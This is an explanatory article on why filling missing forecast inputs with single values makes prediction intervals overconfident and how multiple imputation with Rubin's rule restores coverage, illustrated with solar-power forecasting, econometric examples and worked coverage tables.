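# Forecast intervals with missing inputs: why single imputation makes them overconfident and what multiple imputation restores

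## Forecast intervals and missing inputs

Forecasting models often have to work from incomplete data. For example, a model can estimate how much electricity a solar plant will produce in the next hour from the previous 24 hours of its hourly output and irradiance (the sunlight reaching the site), which makes 48 inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa, 2026) uses this set-up. Outages, equipment faults and communication failures interrupt such records. Studies cited in the paper put the losses above 10% of readings in some datasets and at 40% in severe cases, with gaps that can last for weeks or months. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so forecasters fill in each one, usually with one plausible value. The resulting forecast doesn't show that values were filled in, but the range of uncertainty around it is too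 narrow because the calculation treats a guess as a measurement.

That range is a *forecast interval*: a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Many texts, among them Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, use the name "prediction interval" for the same thing. The stated probability is the *nominal level*. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the interval at the 95% level is

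forecast ± 1.96 × σ.

A forecast of 300 kilowatt-hours with σ = 30 thus gives an interval from about 241 to 359. A grid operator scheduling reserve power cares about the lower end at least as much as about the forecast.

The nominal level is the coverage that intervals are designed to have. To check it, the forecaster collects many past forecasts and calculates the *empirical coverage*, the share of actual outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If 880 of 1,000 hourly outcomes fell inside 95% intervals, the empirical coverage is 88% and the intervals are *overconfident*. Intervals with coverage above the nominal level are conservative. A single hour is not enough to judge, since sound 95% intervals miss one time in twenty. Overconfidence is common even with complete data. Chatfield observed that more than 5% of outcomes typically fall outside 95% intervals, partly because fitted models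 are wrong or the world changes. Missing inputs are a separate cause. In the solar experiment of Pashmchi and colleagues, normal-based 95% intervals covered only 74% to 85% of outcomes when one value filled each gap.

A forecast interval gives a range for a future value, such as the plant's output at noon tomorrow, while a *confidence interval* gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as its average output at noon in June. Suppose noon output varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator has records of 100 past noons. The 95% confidence interval for the average is ±1.96 × 10/√100, or about ±2. The forecast interval for tomorrow's noon is ±1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/100), or about ±19.7. With 10,000 noons, the confidence interval shrinks to ±0.2 but the forecast interval stays at ±19.6, because more records don't reduce the day-to-day variation from clouds.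 Chatfield notes that some authors call both "confidence intervals". The distinction matters here because statisticians invented multiple imputation, the main remedy for intervals that are too narrow because of missing data, with confidence intervals in mind.

### Gaps in the history and gaps in the current input

Values can be missing from the training data or from the test input. The *training data* are the historical record a developer uses to fit the forecasting model. In the solar case, each training row pairs a 24-hour window of readings with the output of the following hour. The *test input* is the window available when the forecast is made. A gap in the training data makes the model a little less reliable for every later forecast, whereas a gap in the test input affects only one forecast but can affect it badly.

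Deleting incomplete rows is a legitimate option for training data, but it shrinks the sample, and sliding windows make the loss large. A single lost output reading spoils 25 rows, 24 in which it is an input and one in which it is the value to predict. Deletion does not help when the test input is incomplete, because the forecast has to start from that row. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) make the same point about prediction in general in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*. After a week-long outage in the output record, the next 23 hourly forecasts still have at least one gap in their inputs, even though the logger is working again.

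Dropping the missing inputs and forecasting from the rest requires a separate model for each *missingness pattern*, that is, each combination of missing inputs. If each of the 24 output readings can be present or missing, there are 2²⁴ patterns, nearly 17 million. Only a small part of them will ever occur, but the developer does not know in advance which.

Most forecasters therefore impute, which means that they fill the gaps with estimated values. These values come from an *imputation model*, which is distinct from the forecasting model that then uses them. The imputation model has less information at forecast time than it would in a retrospective analysis. In *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, Austin, White and colleagues (2021) advise analysts who are estimating a relationship from past data to include the outcome variable in the imputation model. Forecasters can't do this, because the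 outcome is what they are predicting. Later readings may be unavailable too. In *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring*, van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues (2023) compared five methods on hospital recordings and found that a straight line between the readings on either side of a gap generally gave the smallest errors. A forecaster can't draw that line if the gap runs up to the present, because there is no later reading. An imputation model also can't be estimated from one new row, so the developer has to fit it beforehand on the training data.

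### Why readings go missing

An imputation model learns from the occasions when a reading was present. Whether it also works when the reading was absent depends on why it was absent. In 1976, Donald Rubin classified the possibilities into three *missingness mechanisms*, which Stef van Buuren (2018) illustrates with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

- Readings are *missing completely at random* when every reading has the same chance of being absent. The scale's batteries ran out, which has no connection with what anyone was weighing.
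- Readings are *missing at random* when that chance is the same only within groups that the observed data define. The scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and somebody recorded the surface each time.
- Readings are *missing not at random* when neither condition holds. The scale fails more often under heavy objects, so the absent weights tend to exceed the recorded ones, and the record may give no hint of it.

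The name "missing at random" misleads many people. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains that values missing at random may differ systematically from the observed ones, provided that other observed variables account for the difference. For example, a solar plant's logger that overheats on bright days loses high readings more often than low ones. If the irradiance record is complete, an imputation model can still fill the gaps fairly, using other equally bright hours. If instead the logger cut out whenever output passed some threshold, the values would be missing "not at random". The equally bright hours with surviving readings would be those with lower output, so the filled values would be too low. Austin and colleagues point out that no test separates "at random" from "not at random", so the analyst has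 to judge from knowledge of the subject. Most modern imputation methods assume "at random" by default.

In forecasting, a missing input may carry information about the outcome itself, a complication that Rubin's scheme did not single out. Josse and colleagues construct an example in which an input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome on average equals the input when the input is present but three times the input when it is missing. A model trained on complete rows forecasts the input's own value. Filling the gap with the mean, or with any number of plausible draws, gives a forecast that averages 1/2, while the right answer is 3/2. The gaps occur regardless of the input's value, so they would look like the most harmless kind to anyone examining only the inputs. The remedy is to give the model an extra input that marks the value as missing. A similar problem can arise at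 a solar plant. If the fault that stopped the logger also stopped the panels, the next hour's output will be near zero however well the lost readings are reconstructed.

### One value for each gap

*Single imputation* replaces each missing value with one value and treats it as observed. The crudest choice is zero, which is correct for a solar plant's output at midnight but far too low at noon.

Another quick fix is to replace each missing value with the mean of the observed readings. In *Ad-hoc solutions*, van Buuren does this with a record of daily ozone levels in which about a quarter of the values are missing. The standard deviation falls from 33 to 28.7 because about a quarter of the days now have exactly the average value. The correlation with solar radiation drops from 0.35 to 0.30.

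Carrying the last value forward is common for sensors and patient monitors because it needs no model, but the filled value gets older as the gap gets longer. Van Rossum and colleagues cut artificial gaps of 5 to 60 minutes into complete recordings from surgical patients and found that filling errors grew with the length of the gap for every vital sign. Yet a heart rate carried forward for an hour is used in the next calculation in the same way as one measured a minute ago.

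Better fills use the other variables. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from a line fitted to complete cases. *How to generate multiple imputations*, also by van Buuren, uses the example of weekly gas consumption at a house in England, recorded alongside the outdoor temperature. The fitted line is 5.49 − 0.29 × temperature, so a missing week at 5°C is filled with 4.04, the most likely value under the model. But actual weeks scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.86, so the true figure could easily lie anywhere between about 2.4 and 5.7, and the single fill doesn't reflect that uncertainty. The nearest-neighbour average works similarly without a fitted line. For a lost hour of solar output, it averages the outputs of the recorded hours with the most similar irradiance. In *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, Näf (2026) objects that both methods predict a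 value when they should draw one from the distribution of possible values. In the ozone data, the regression fills all lie on one line, which pushes the correlation up to 0.39, whereas mean imputation lowers it.

Single imputation can still produce good point forecasts. Josse and colleagues proved that filling the gaps in an input with one constant, in both the training data and the test input, leads to the best possible point forecast, assuming unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible learning method and values missing at random. However, the fill and the forecasting model have to match. For example, if the outcome is the square of an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is trained only on complete cases, filling a gap with the mean, 1/2, gives a forecast of 1/4 instead of the correct average, 1/3.

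Single imputation makes the forecast interval too narrow because the forecasting model treats a filled 4.04 exactly like a measured one, and the usual formula for σ has no term for the difference. Adding random noise to the regression value restores the spread and the correlations across a whole dataset, but the model still treats a single noisy draw as a measurement. A short variance calculation gives the lost width. Treating imputed values as measured has been close to universal in solar forecasting. Pashmchi and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies that imputed missing solar data, and none of them passed the uncertainty of the imputed values on to the forecast. One of the nine repeated its imputation on resampled data but then fed a single completed dataset to the model that produced intervals.

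### Several values for each gap

The alternative came from survey statistics. *Historic overview*, van Buuren's short history, traces it to 1977, when Fritz Scheuren was working on a joint project of the US Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau. Many people had not reported their income in the March supplement to the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, and the Bureau filled the blanks with a "hot deck", which copies the answer of a similar respondent. Scheuren saw that nobody could properly calculate the variance of results from the completed data, and he asked Rubin what to do. Rubin replied that one filled-in value could not be correct in general, since even a good model leaves the missing answer uncertain. He proposed *multiple imputation*, which draws several plausible values for each gap, makes a complete copy of the dataset with each set of draws, and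 uses the variation between the copies to measure the uncertainty. He thought about five copies would be enough. His 1987 book supplied the formulas for combining the results, now known as Rubin's rules. *Multiple imputation after 18+ years* (Rubin, 1996) explains that he designed the method for public databases whose users are not the people who built them. Those users generally have software for complete data only and know little about why answers are missing. With several completed copies, they can run their ordinary analysis on each.

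Such users usually want a confidence interval for a population quantity, such as average income. Errors in the individual imputed incomes partly cancel when averaged over thousands of households. A forecaster with one incomplete row has no such averaging, and if the missing reading was the last one before the forecast, the whole error in its imputed value can pass into the predicted output.

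## Why one filled-in value makes the interval too narrow

A filled-in value adds more error to the forecast when the forecast responds strongly to that input and the input is hard to estimate from the others. Suppose a solar plant loses its last output reading, and the remaining readings leave two values equally likely, 200 and 300 kilowatt-hours. The model forecasts 190 for the next hour if the input is 200, and 290 if it is 300. When all inputs are present, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 30. Filling the gap with the average, 250, gives a forecast of 240 and a 95% interval of 240 ± 1.96 × 30, or about 181 to 299. But the actual output will scatter around 190 half the time and around 290 the other half, so this interval will contain it only about 62% of the time.

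### The variance that goes missing

Ordinary noise gives the outcome a variance of 30² = 900. Not knowing the lost reading adds 50² = 2,500, because the right forecast is 50 above or below the middle depending on that reading. The total is 3,400, a standard deviation of about 58, nearly twice the 30 used for the interval.

The general version is the *law of total variance*, a standard identity. It splits the variance of any quantity into the average variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. In this case each "group" is one possible set of values for the missing inputs. Write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ε, where X stands for all the inputs, f(X) is the average outcome for those inputs and ε is noise with variance σ². Then

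Var(Y | observed inputs) = average of Var(Y | all inputs) + variance of f(X), both given the observed inputs
= σ² + V.

The first term, σ², is the *noise variance*, which would remain even if no reading were lost. The second, V, is the *missing-input variance*, the variance of the forecast caused by not knowing the missing inputs. An interval that treats the filled value as known uses σ² and leaves out V.

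The split holds only if the noise is the same whether or not a reading is missing. When a missing reading is itself informative, as when one fault stops both the logger and the panels, the forecaster needs to condition the variance on which readings are missing as well as on the observed values.

V is zero only when the observed inputs determine the missing one exactly or the forecast doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, V stays the same size however much training data the developer collects. By contrast, Chatfield notes that the error in the model's estimated coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of past observations, and he considers it a concern mainly when n is below about 50. Ten more years of solar records would improve both the forecasting model and the imputation model, but they would not recover last hour's missing reading. A second sensor would reduce V by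 narrowing the range of plausible values for that reading.

### How wide the interval should be

When the outcome depends linearly on inputs that follow a normal distribution, V has an exact formula. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, derive the shortest interval that reaches its nominal level for someone who knows the true model, the observed values and the missingness pattern. At the 95% level its length is

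2 × 1.96 × √(β′Σβ + σ²).

Here β lists the coefficients of the missing inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those inputs given the observed ones, meaning the uncertainty that remains after the observed values have told the forecaster what they can. The term β′Σβ is V. With one missing input it is β²s², the squared coefficient times the input's remaining variance. With two it is

β₁²s₁² + β₂²s₂² + 2β₁β₂c,

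where c is the covariance between the two remaining errors. Neighbouring hours of solar output tend to be off in the same direction, so c is positive, and if both coefficients are positive too, losing two adjacent readings costs more than the sum of losing each alone. If the coefficients have opposite signs, the errors partly cancel.

In this model, the right interval width depends on which inputs are missing, not on the values of the observed ones. Even if the noise level is constant, forecast uncertainty differs between rows with different missing inputs, so no single width is right for every row.

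Losing a strong predictor widens the interval most because the formula squares its coefficient. Zaffran and colleagues use a simulated design with ten inputs of unit variance, a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, and noise of variance 1. The largest coefficient is 3, and the four smallest are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in absolute value. When every input is observed, the 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the forecast. By the formula, it extends 2.07 when the four weakest inputs are missing and 3.39 when only the strongest is missing. The number of inputs missing from a row is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty of its forecast.

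Let the outcome be 2 × X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise and both inputs have variance 1 and the inputs have a correlation of 0.8. If X₁ is missing from the test input, the best guess for it is 0.8 × X₂, and the variance around that guess is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The coefficient of 2 turns this into V = 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives a total of 2.44, so the interval should reach 1.96 × √2.44 = 3.06 either side of the forecast. Treating the guess as a measurement leaves out V, and the interval reaches only 1.96 either side.

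That interval has an actual coverage of about 79%. To see why, note that the forecast error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √(σ² + V), while the interval extends only 1.96σ. Measured in the error's own standard deviations, it extends 1.96/√(1 + V/σ²). The coverage is therefore

2Φ(1.96/√(1 + V/σ²)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Only the ratio of V to σ² matters.

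| V/σ² | Correct half-width, in units of σ | Coverage of the ±1.96σ interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 93.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.19 | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 2.77 | 83.4% |
| 1.44 | 3.06 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 3.39 | 74.2% |
| 3 | 3.92 | 67.3% |

At the top of the table, where the missing input increases the variance by a tenth, coverage falls by about one point, which few forecasters would notice. Coverage falls more for precise models because a small σ² makes V/σ² large. If a forecaster halves the noise variance by improving the model but learns nothing more about the missing reading, V/σ² doubles and the intervals miss more often on incomplete rows.

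Single imputation increases the share of outcomes outside the interval by a larger factor at higher nominal levels. If V equals σ², outcomes fall outside a 95% interval 16.6% of the time, about three times the intended rate. They fall outside a 99% interval 6.9% of the time, about seven times the intended rate, which is a problem for anyone using such intervals to guard against rare shortages.

The formula can also be used to estimate V from measured coverage. Pashmchi and colleagues measured coverage of 74% to 85% in their solar experiment. That would correspond to a V of roughly 0.9 to 2 times σ² if missing inputs were the only cause of the low coverage and affected every hour equally. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so these ratios are only rough estimates.

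### Worse fills, and fills with noise added

The 79% coverage assumes the best possible fill, the average of X₁ given X₂. Filling in the overall mean of X₁, which is zero, ignores the information in X₂. Across many such rows, the error variance rises from 2.44 to 5, and the ±1.96 interval covers about 62% of outcomes.

Adding random noise to each filled-in value restores the spread of a dataset but makes the filled-in values less accurate. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, simulated a variable with half its values missing, where the other variables explained a fifth of its variance. Adding noise to the regression predictions doubled the average squared error of the filled-in values, from 0.40 to 0.80.

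Filling a gap with a random draw instead of the best guess is worthwhile for an analyst estimating a correlation, but it does little for a forecaster with one incomplete row and one draw. The error in the filled-in value now has two parts, each with variance 0.36: the true value's distance from the best guess and the draw's distance from it. In the example above, this raises the forecast's error variance to σ² + 2V = 3.88. If the interval still extends only 1.96 on either side of the forecast, its coverage falls from 79% to about 68%. A single draw makes the forecast worse without widening the interval. Several draws are useful because the forecaster can see how much the resulting forecasts differ.

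### Curved relations

In a linear model, the best guess for the missing input gives the best forecast, so the interval is centred correctly but too narrow. If the relation is curved, filling in the best guess also shifts the centre. In the squared-input example from Josse and colleagues, filling in the mean gives 1/4 instead of 1/3. The difference of 1/12 is the variance of the missing input, because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance.

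For example, the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. If a missing wind speed is equally likely to be 6 or 10 metres per second, the average of the two cubes, 216 and 1,000, is 608. Filling in the average speed, 8, gives a cube of 512, so the forecast is 16% too low. When the curve bends the other way, for instance because a plant's output levels off near its maximum, the forecast is too high.

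A shift in the forecast's centre adds its own square to the expected squared error, which becomes σ² + V + shift². In the example of Josse and colleagues, V is 4/45, or about 0.089, and the squared shift is 1/144, or about 0.007, so most of the added error still comes from the omitted spread. Adding V to the variance widens the interval but leaves it off-centre. Averaging the forecasts from many draws corrects the centre, as Josse and colleagues prove for values missing at random.

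Redundant inputs remove both problems. Josse and colleagues also consider two identical inputs, one of which is sometimes missing. Filling the gap with the overall mean still gives the wrong forecast, but copying the other input gives the right one because it supplies the exact missing value. Two irradiance sensors side by side are nearly identical inputs. If the second sensor adds any error, the shift returns when the relation is curved, though it may be small.

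### The case for a single fill

So far, both the forecasting model and σ have come from complete rows, but neither has to. Josse and colleagues' result that one constant can give the best possible point forecast depends on using the same fill in training. Suppose the fill for a missing output reading is always 137.2. Almost no measured reading equals 137.2 exactly, so a sufficiently flexible learner can use that value to identify the rows with missing readings. It can then learn a separate forecast for those rows, even if 137.2 is a poor estimate of the missing readings.

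Josse and colleagues point out the advantage of filling gaps with a value outside the possible range, such as −999. They also warn against using a different fill at forecast time, such as the mean of the new data instead of the training mean, because the learner could then no longer use the fill to detect missing inputs.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, extend the result to other imputation rules and to values missing not at random, again assuming unlimited data. They conclude that, contrary to statistical habit, the imputed value should stand out as much as possible when the goal is prediction, and should resemble the missing value as closely as possible only when the goal is to estimate a relationship. They also note that single imputation is practical, because running a model on several completed versions of every new row takes time and storage,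 and many applications need an answer at once.

These results depend heavily on how flexible the learner is. Take the earlier model again, 2 × X₁ + X₂, with X₁ sometimes missing and zero as the fill. When X₁ is present, the right weight on X₂ is 1. When X₁ is missing, X₂ has to stand in for it as well, and the right weight is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. A linear regression has only one weight for X₂, so it settles on a compromise that suits neither kind of row. Adding an input that marks the gap doesn't fix this, since it shifts the forecast by a constant and leaves the weight unchanged. A decision tree or neural network can learn both weights, given enough rows. Bertsimas and colleagues instead let the coefficients of a linear regression change with the set of available inputs. In their experiments this did about as well as imputation when values were missing at random, and their methods improved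 accuracy by 6% when the data were strongly not missing at random.

The argument so far concerns the point forecast, but Zaffran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for intervals. They use *quantile regression*, which estimates the ends of the interval directly, without computing σ. To find the upper end of a 95% interval, the developer trains a model to predict the value that 97.5% of outcomes stay below. The training penalty is 0.975 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.025 for each unit by which it falls short. The prediction that minimises the average penalty is the 97.5% quantile. A second model with the weights reversed gives the lower end.

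Zaffran and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible quantile regression trained on singly imputed inputs finds the best possible quantiles for almost every smooth imputation rule. If the outcome has a continuous distribution, the resulting intervals have correct coverage for every missingness pattern and every set of observed values. This holds whatever the reason values are missing, even if they are missing not at random. In the linear example, the regression would learn to place the interval's ends 1.96 from the forecast when X₁ is present and 3.06 when it is missing.

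So single imputation does not always make intervals too narrow, but this result assumes unlimited data. The model needs training rows with the same gaps and known outcomes, and a developer who deletes incomplete rows before training removes all of them. Even if the developer keeps every row, some patterns of gaps will be rare. If each of ten inputs is missing 20% of the time, independently, a particular pattern with five gaps appears about once in 9,500 rows. One row is not enough to estimate a 97.5% quantile, so the model has to extrapolate from other patterns. In simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, a neural network trained in this way gave intervals whose length hardly changed with the number of missing inputs, even though it received the missingness pattern as extra inputs.

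### Where the error spread comes from

Many forecasters estimate one σ from past errors and put ±1.96σ around every forecast instead of using quantile regression. Whether these intervals are overconfident depends on which past errors the forecasters use.

If σ² is estimated from errors on complete rows, it doesn't include the variance from missing inputs, and coverage on incomplete rows is as shown in the table above. In the linear example, with 20% of rows incomplete, the interval contains 95% of outcomes on complete rows and 79% on incomplete rows, or 91.8% overall.

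Suppose instead that the forecaster pools the errors from all rows, complete and imputed. The pooled variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.44 = 1.288, so every interval extends 1.96 × √1.288 = 2.22 on either side of the forecast. Overall coverage is 94.8%, close to the 95% target, but it averages 97.4% for complete rows, where the interval is wider than necessary, and 84.6% for incomplete rows, where it is much too narrow.

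Rarer gaps make the contrast worse. The following figures use the same model and change only the share of rows that lack X₁.

| Share of rows incomplete | Overall coverage | Coverage on complete rows | Coverage on incomplete rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% |

With 5% of rows incomplete, overall coverage exactly matches the nominal level, but one in five outcomes falls outside the interval when the reading is missing. A forecaster who checks only overall coverage would miss this. Those hours may be the ones that matter to a grid operator, because a storm that cuts a plant's communications can also make its output hard to predict.

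Estimating the spread separately for each missingness pattern would fix this in principle, but it runs into the same shortage of rows as before. One way around the shortage is to take complete past rows, delete the inputs that are missing now, fill them in with the same imputation model and measure the forecast errors. If values are missing completely at random, the variance of those errors includes both σ² and V in the right proportions. Zaffran and colleagues base their conformal method on this kind of deliberate deletion, setting interval widths from errors on held-out data.

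### The older version in econometrics

This problem also arises in economics when no records have been lost. A model that forecasts next year's consumer spending from income needs next year's income, which isn't known yet. Econometricians call such an input an *exogenous variable* because its value comes from outside the model. The forecaster has to guess that value, and the usual formula for the interval treats the guess as the true value.

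Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, gave formulas for the standard error of a forecast when the future inputs are uncertain, for a single equation and for a system of equations. He also discussed the difficulty of defining forecast intervals in this case. Schmidt (1978), in *A Note on Dynamic Simulation Forecasts and Stochastic Forecast-Period Exogenous Variables*, studied the same problem in dynamic simulations, where the forecast for one period becomes an input for the next.

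The variance is easy to write down for one input x with true coefficient β. Suppose the guess for x has an error variance of s², the estimated coefficient has an error variance of v, and the two errors are independent and average zero. The variance of the forecast error is then

σ² + x²v + β²s² + s²v.

The usual regression formula includes only the first two of the four terms. The third is V. In the linear example (β = 2, s² = 0.36, σ² = 1), with an input value of 1 and a coefficient standard error of 0.1, the terms are 1, 0.01, 1.44 and 0.0036. The usual formula therefore omits V, the largest term, even though it includes the much smaller 0.01.

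The last term comes from multiplying two errors, and the product of two normal variables is not normal. *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) objects to intervals based on ±1.96 standard deviations because the forecast error is non-normal even when the guesses for the inputs are normal. The paper proposes a bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the forecast error by resampling instead of assuming its shape. In simulations, the coverage of its intervals came close to the nominal level. The product term is too small to matter in the example above, but it becomes important when the coefficient and the input are both poorly known.

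Tashman (2018) repeated the warning to practising forecasters in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, writing that the standard intervals are "erroneously narrow" whenever the future inputs are neither known nor under the forecaster's control. Chatfield had already noted that when people forecast the inputs by judgement, it isn't clear how to adjust the interval.

A worked example in the online textbook chapter *9.3 Forecasting* shows how filling in an input can make intervals misleadingly narrow. The model forecasts growth in US consumer spending from income growth. The example fills in average income growth for all eight future periods, which is mean imputation. The intervals are narrower than those of an earlier model without income, because income explains part of the past variation in spending. If future income growth is unpredictable, however, knowing that income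 matters doesn't reduce the uncertainty about future spending. The part of the variance that income explained has moved from σ² to V, and V is not in the formula. The chapter does say that the intervals should be interpreted as conditional on the assumed values of the input.

Economic forecasts usually lack the same inputs every time, so a developer who tests the model on past forecasts made with guessed inputs will find V in all the errors. Gaps in sensor records come and go, so the correct interval width changes from one forecast to the next. Crop forecasts are more like the sensor case. In *Predictive Densities for Shire Level Wheat Yield in Western Australia*, Griffiths, Newton and O'Donnell (2001) forecast wheat yields in five districts at four points in time. Yield depends heavily on rainfall during germination, growth and flowering, so the uncertainty of each forecast depends on which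 of those rains have already fallen. Their 2010 paper, *Predictive densities for models with stochastic regressors and inequality constraints*, describes the general approach, which combines the noise, the uncertainty in the coefficients and the uncertainty in inputs not yet observed into one distribution for the yield.

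## How several imputations widen the interval

Multiple imputation estimates the missing-input variance V from the spread of forecasts made with different plausible values for the missing readings. If the forecasts barely differ, the missing readings have little effect on them and the interval stays narrow. The forecaster needs no formula for V, so the method works with any forecasting model.

### The procedure

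Pashmchi and colleagues describe the method for solar output. For a trained forecasting model and one incomplete test input, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw B values for each gap from the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed ones. This produces B completed copies of the test input.
2. Run the forecasting model on each copy, which gives the forecasts f₁, …, f_B.
3. Average them. The average, f̄, is the point forecast.
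4. Combine the variances by *Rubin's rule*: total variance = W + (1 + 1/B) × S². W is the average variance within imputations, here the noise variance σ². S² is the variance between imputations, the sum of the squared differences between each forecast and f̄, divided by B − 1.
5. Form the interval, f̄ ± 1.96 × √(total variance) at the 95% level.

In the earlier linear model, 2 × X₁ + X₂ + noise, with σ² = 1 and V = 1.44, suppose X₂ is 1 and X₁ is missing. The plausible values of X₁ then have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Five draws might be 0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3, which give forecasts of 1.4, 4.0, 2.8, 1.8 and 3.6. These forecasts have a mean of 2.72 and a variance of 1.25. Rubin's rule gives a total variance of 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.50, so the interval is 2.72 ± 3.10. The interval from the true model would be 2.6 ± 3.06.

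In the full version of Pashmchi and colleagues' method, the training record also has gaps. Each round fills them with new draws, trains a separate model on the completed record, and uses that model to forecast from one completed copy of the test input. The forecasts vary because the test inputs and the models differ, and S² includes both sources of variation.

### Where the factor 1 + 1/B comes from

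The error of the averaged forecast has three parts. The noise contributes σ². The true value of the missing input lies some distance from the centre of its plausible range, which contributes V. The average of B random draws also misses that centre, and since an average of B independent values has 1/B of the variance of one, this contributes V/B. The draws do not depend on where the true value happens to be, so the variances add:

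error variance = σ² + V + V/B = σ² + (1 + 1/B) × V.

The sample variance S² equals V on average, so putting it in place of V gives Rubin's rule.

Rubin derived the rule for estimates of population quantities. In the textbook chapter *Why and when multiple imputation works*, Van Buuren splits the total the same way and warns that leaving out the 1/B term makes confidence intervals too short when B is small. For such estimates, W is the squared standard error, whereas in forecasting it is the noise variance of a single outcome.

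With one draw, the error variance is σ² + 2V, which led to the 68% coverage found earlier, and V cannot be estimated from a single forecast. With five draws, the error variance is 2.73, and the interval should extend 3.24 on either side of the forecast. Without the 1/B term, it would extend only 3.06 and cover 93.6% of outcomes, even if the forecaster knew V exactly.

The same correction appears in weather forecasting. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of this *ensemble* to measure uncertainty. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) states that, for a reliable ensemble of N members, the squared error of the ensemble average should match the variance of the members multiplied by (N + 1)/(N − 1). The variance here is calculated by dividing by N. If it is calculated by dividing by N − 1, as is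 more common, the multiplier becomes 1 + 1/N. The formula has no separate σ² because each member is supposed to be a possible outcome.

### How many draws

Five draws increase the ideal interval's half-width only slightly, from 3.06 to 3.24, but they give a poor estimate of V. The sample variance of five normally distributed values has a standard deviation of about 71% of the true variance. In the example, the estimate of V will often be below 0.5 or above 2.5, and the interval's width changes with it. The table shows the half-width if V were known and the range that contains 95% of the half-widths a forecaster would calculate from an estimated V.

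| B | Half-width with V known | Range of calculated half-widths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.24 | 2.2 to 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.11 | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| 50 | 3.08 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.8 to 3.3 |

Two forecasters with the same data, the same model and five draws each could therefore report intervals that differ by a factor of two.

An interval that is sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide adds more misses when it is narrow than it avoids when it is wide, so coverage averages about 93% at B = 5 and about 94% at B = 10. Pashmchi and colleagues keep the multiplier of 1.96, but Rubin replaced it with a larger one from the t distribution, which allows for a variance estimated from few values. Its degrees of freedom are (B − 1)/λ², where λ is the share of the total variance due to the missing data. In the example, λ is 1.73/2.73, or 0.63, which gives about 10 degrees of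 freedom and a multiplier of 2.23, so the interval reaches about 3.68.

Early work on the choice of B looked mainly at averages. Rubin and Schenker (1986), in *Multiple Imputation for Interval Estimation from Simple Random Samples with Ignorable Nonresponse*, found that intervals for a population mean had accurate coverage in common cases with two imputations per missing value. To keep coverage within two percentage points of the nominal level, they suggested increasing from two imputations to three as the share of missing answers rose from 10% to 60%. The textbook section *How many imputations?* explains why so few can be enough. With 30% of the information missing, five imputations make an interval only about 3% longer than infinitely many would. The same formula applies to forecasts if the share of missing information is V/(σ² + V). In the example that share is 59%, so five imputations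 make the interval about 6% longer.

More recent advice is to use 20 to 100 imputations, because researchers also want the calculated uncertainty to stay the same if somebody repeats the imputation. To see how unstable the results from five imputations are, von Hippel (2016, *How many imputations do you need?*) estimated the average body mass index of American schoolchildren from data with 76% of the values missing. He used a pilot analysis with five imputations to calculate how many the final analysis needed, and repeated this 100 times. The recommended number ranged from 4 to 266, compared with 22 to 167 when the pilot used 20 imputations.

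Von Hippel's rule is

B = 1 + ½ × (γ/c)²,

where γ is the share of missing information and c is the relative variation in the standard error that the analyst will tolerate. The same algebra holds for the width of a forecast interval. To keep the typical variation to 5% in the example, a forecaster needs about 71 draws. If V were only a quarter of σ², γ would be 0.2 and nine draws would do.

In the solar experiment, coverage differed little between B = 5 and B = 10, and Pashmchi and colleagues concluded that five imputations are adequate, citing a similar remark by Rubin. This fits the calculation above, in which coverage differs by only about a point. But coverage is an average over many hours, so it can look steady even when the width of the interval for a single hour depends heavily on the draws. A grid operator who sets reserves from one interval at a time therefore has reason to use more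 than five imputations.

With one trained model, forecasting from 100 draws for one row takes the same compute as ordinary forecasts for 100 rows. Training 100 models on 100 completed histories takes far more. A developer can instead train five models and give each one 20 completed test inputs, but Rubin's rule then needs adjusting because forecasts from the same model are not independent.

### Normal intervals and pooled draws

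Rubin's rule gives a variance, and the ±1.96 interval also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. In the solar plant example, the lost reading was either 200 or 300 kilowatt-hours, giving a forecast of 190 or 290, and the noise standard deviation was 30. The total variance is 3,400, and the normal interval runs from about 126 to 354. It covers 98.4% of outcomes, more than the intended 95%, because two separate clusters have thinner tails than a normal distribution with the same variance.

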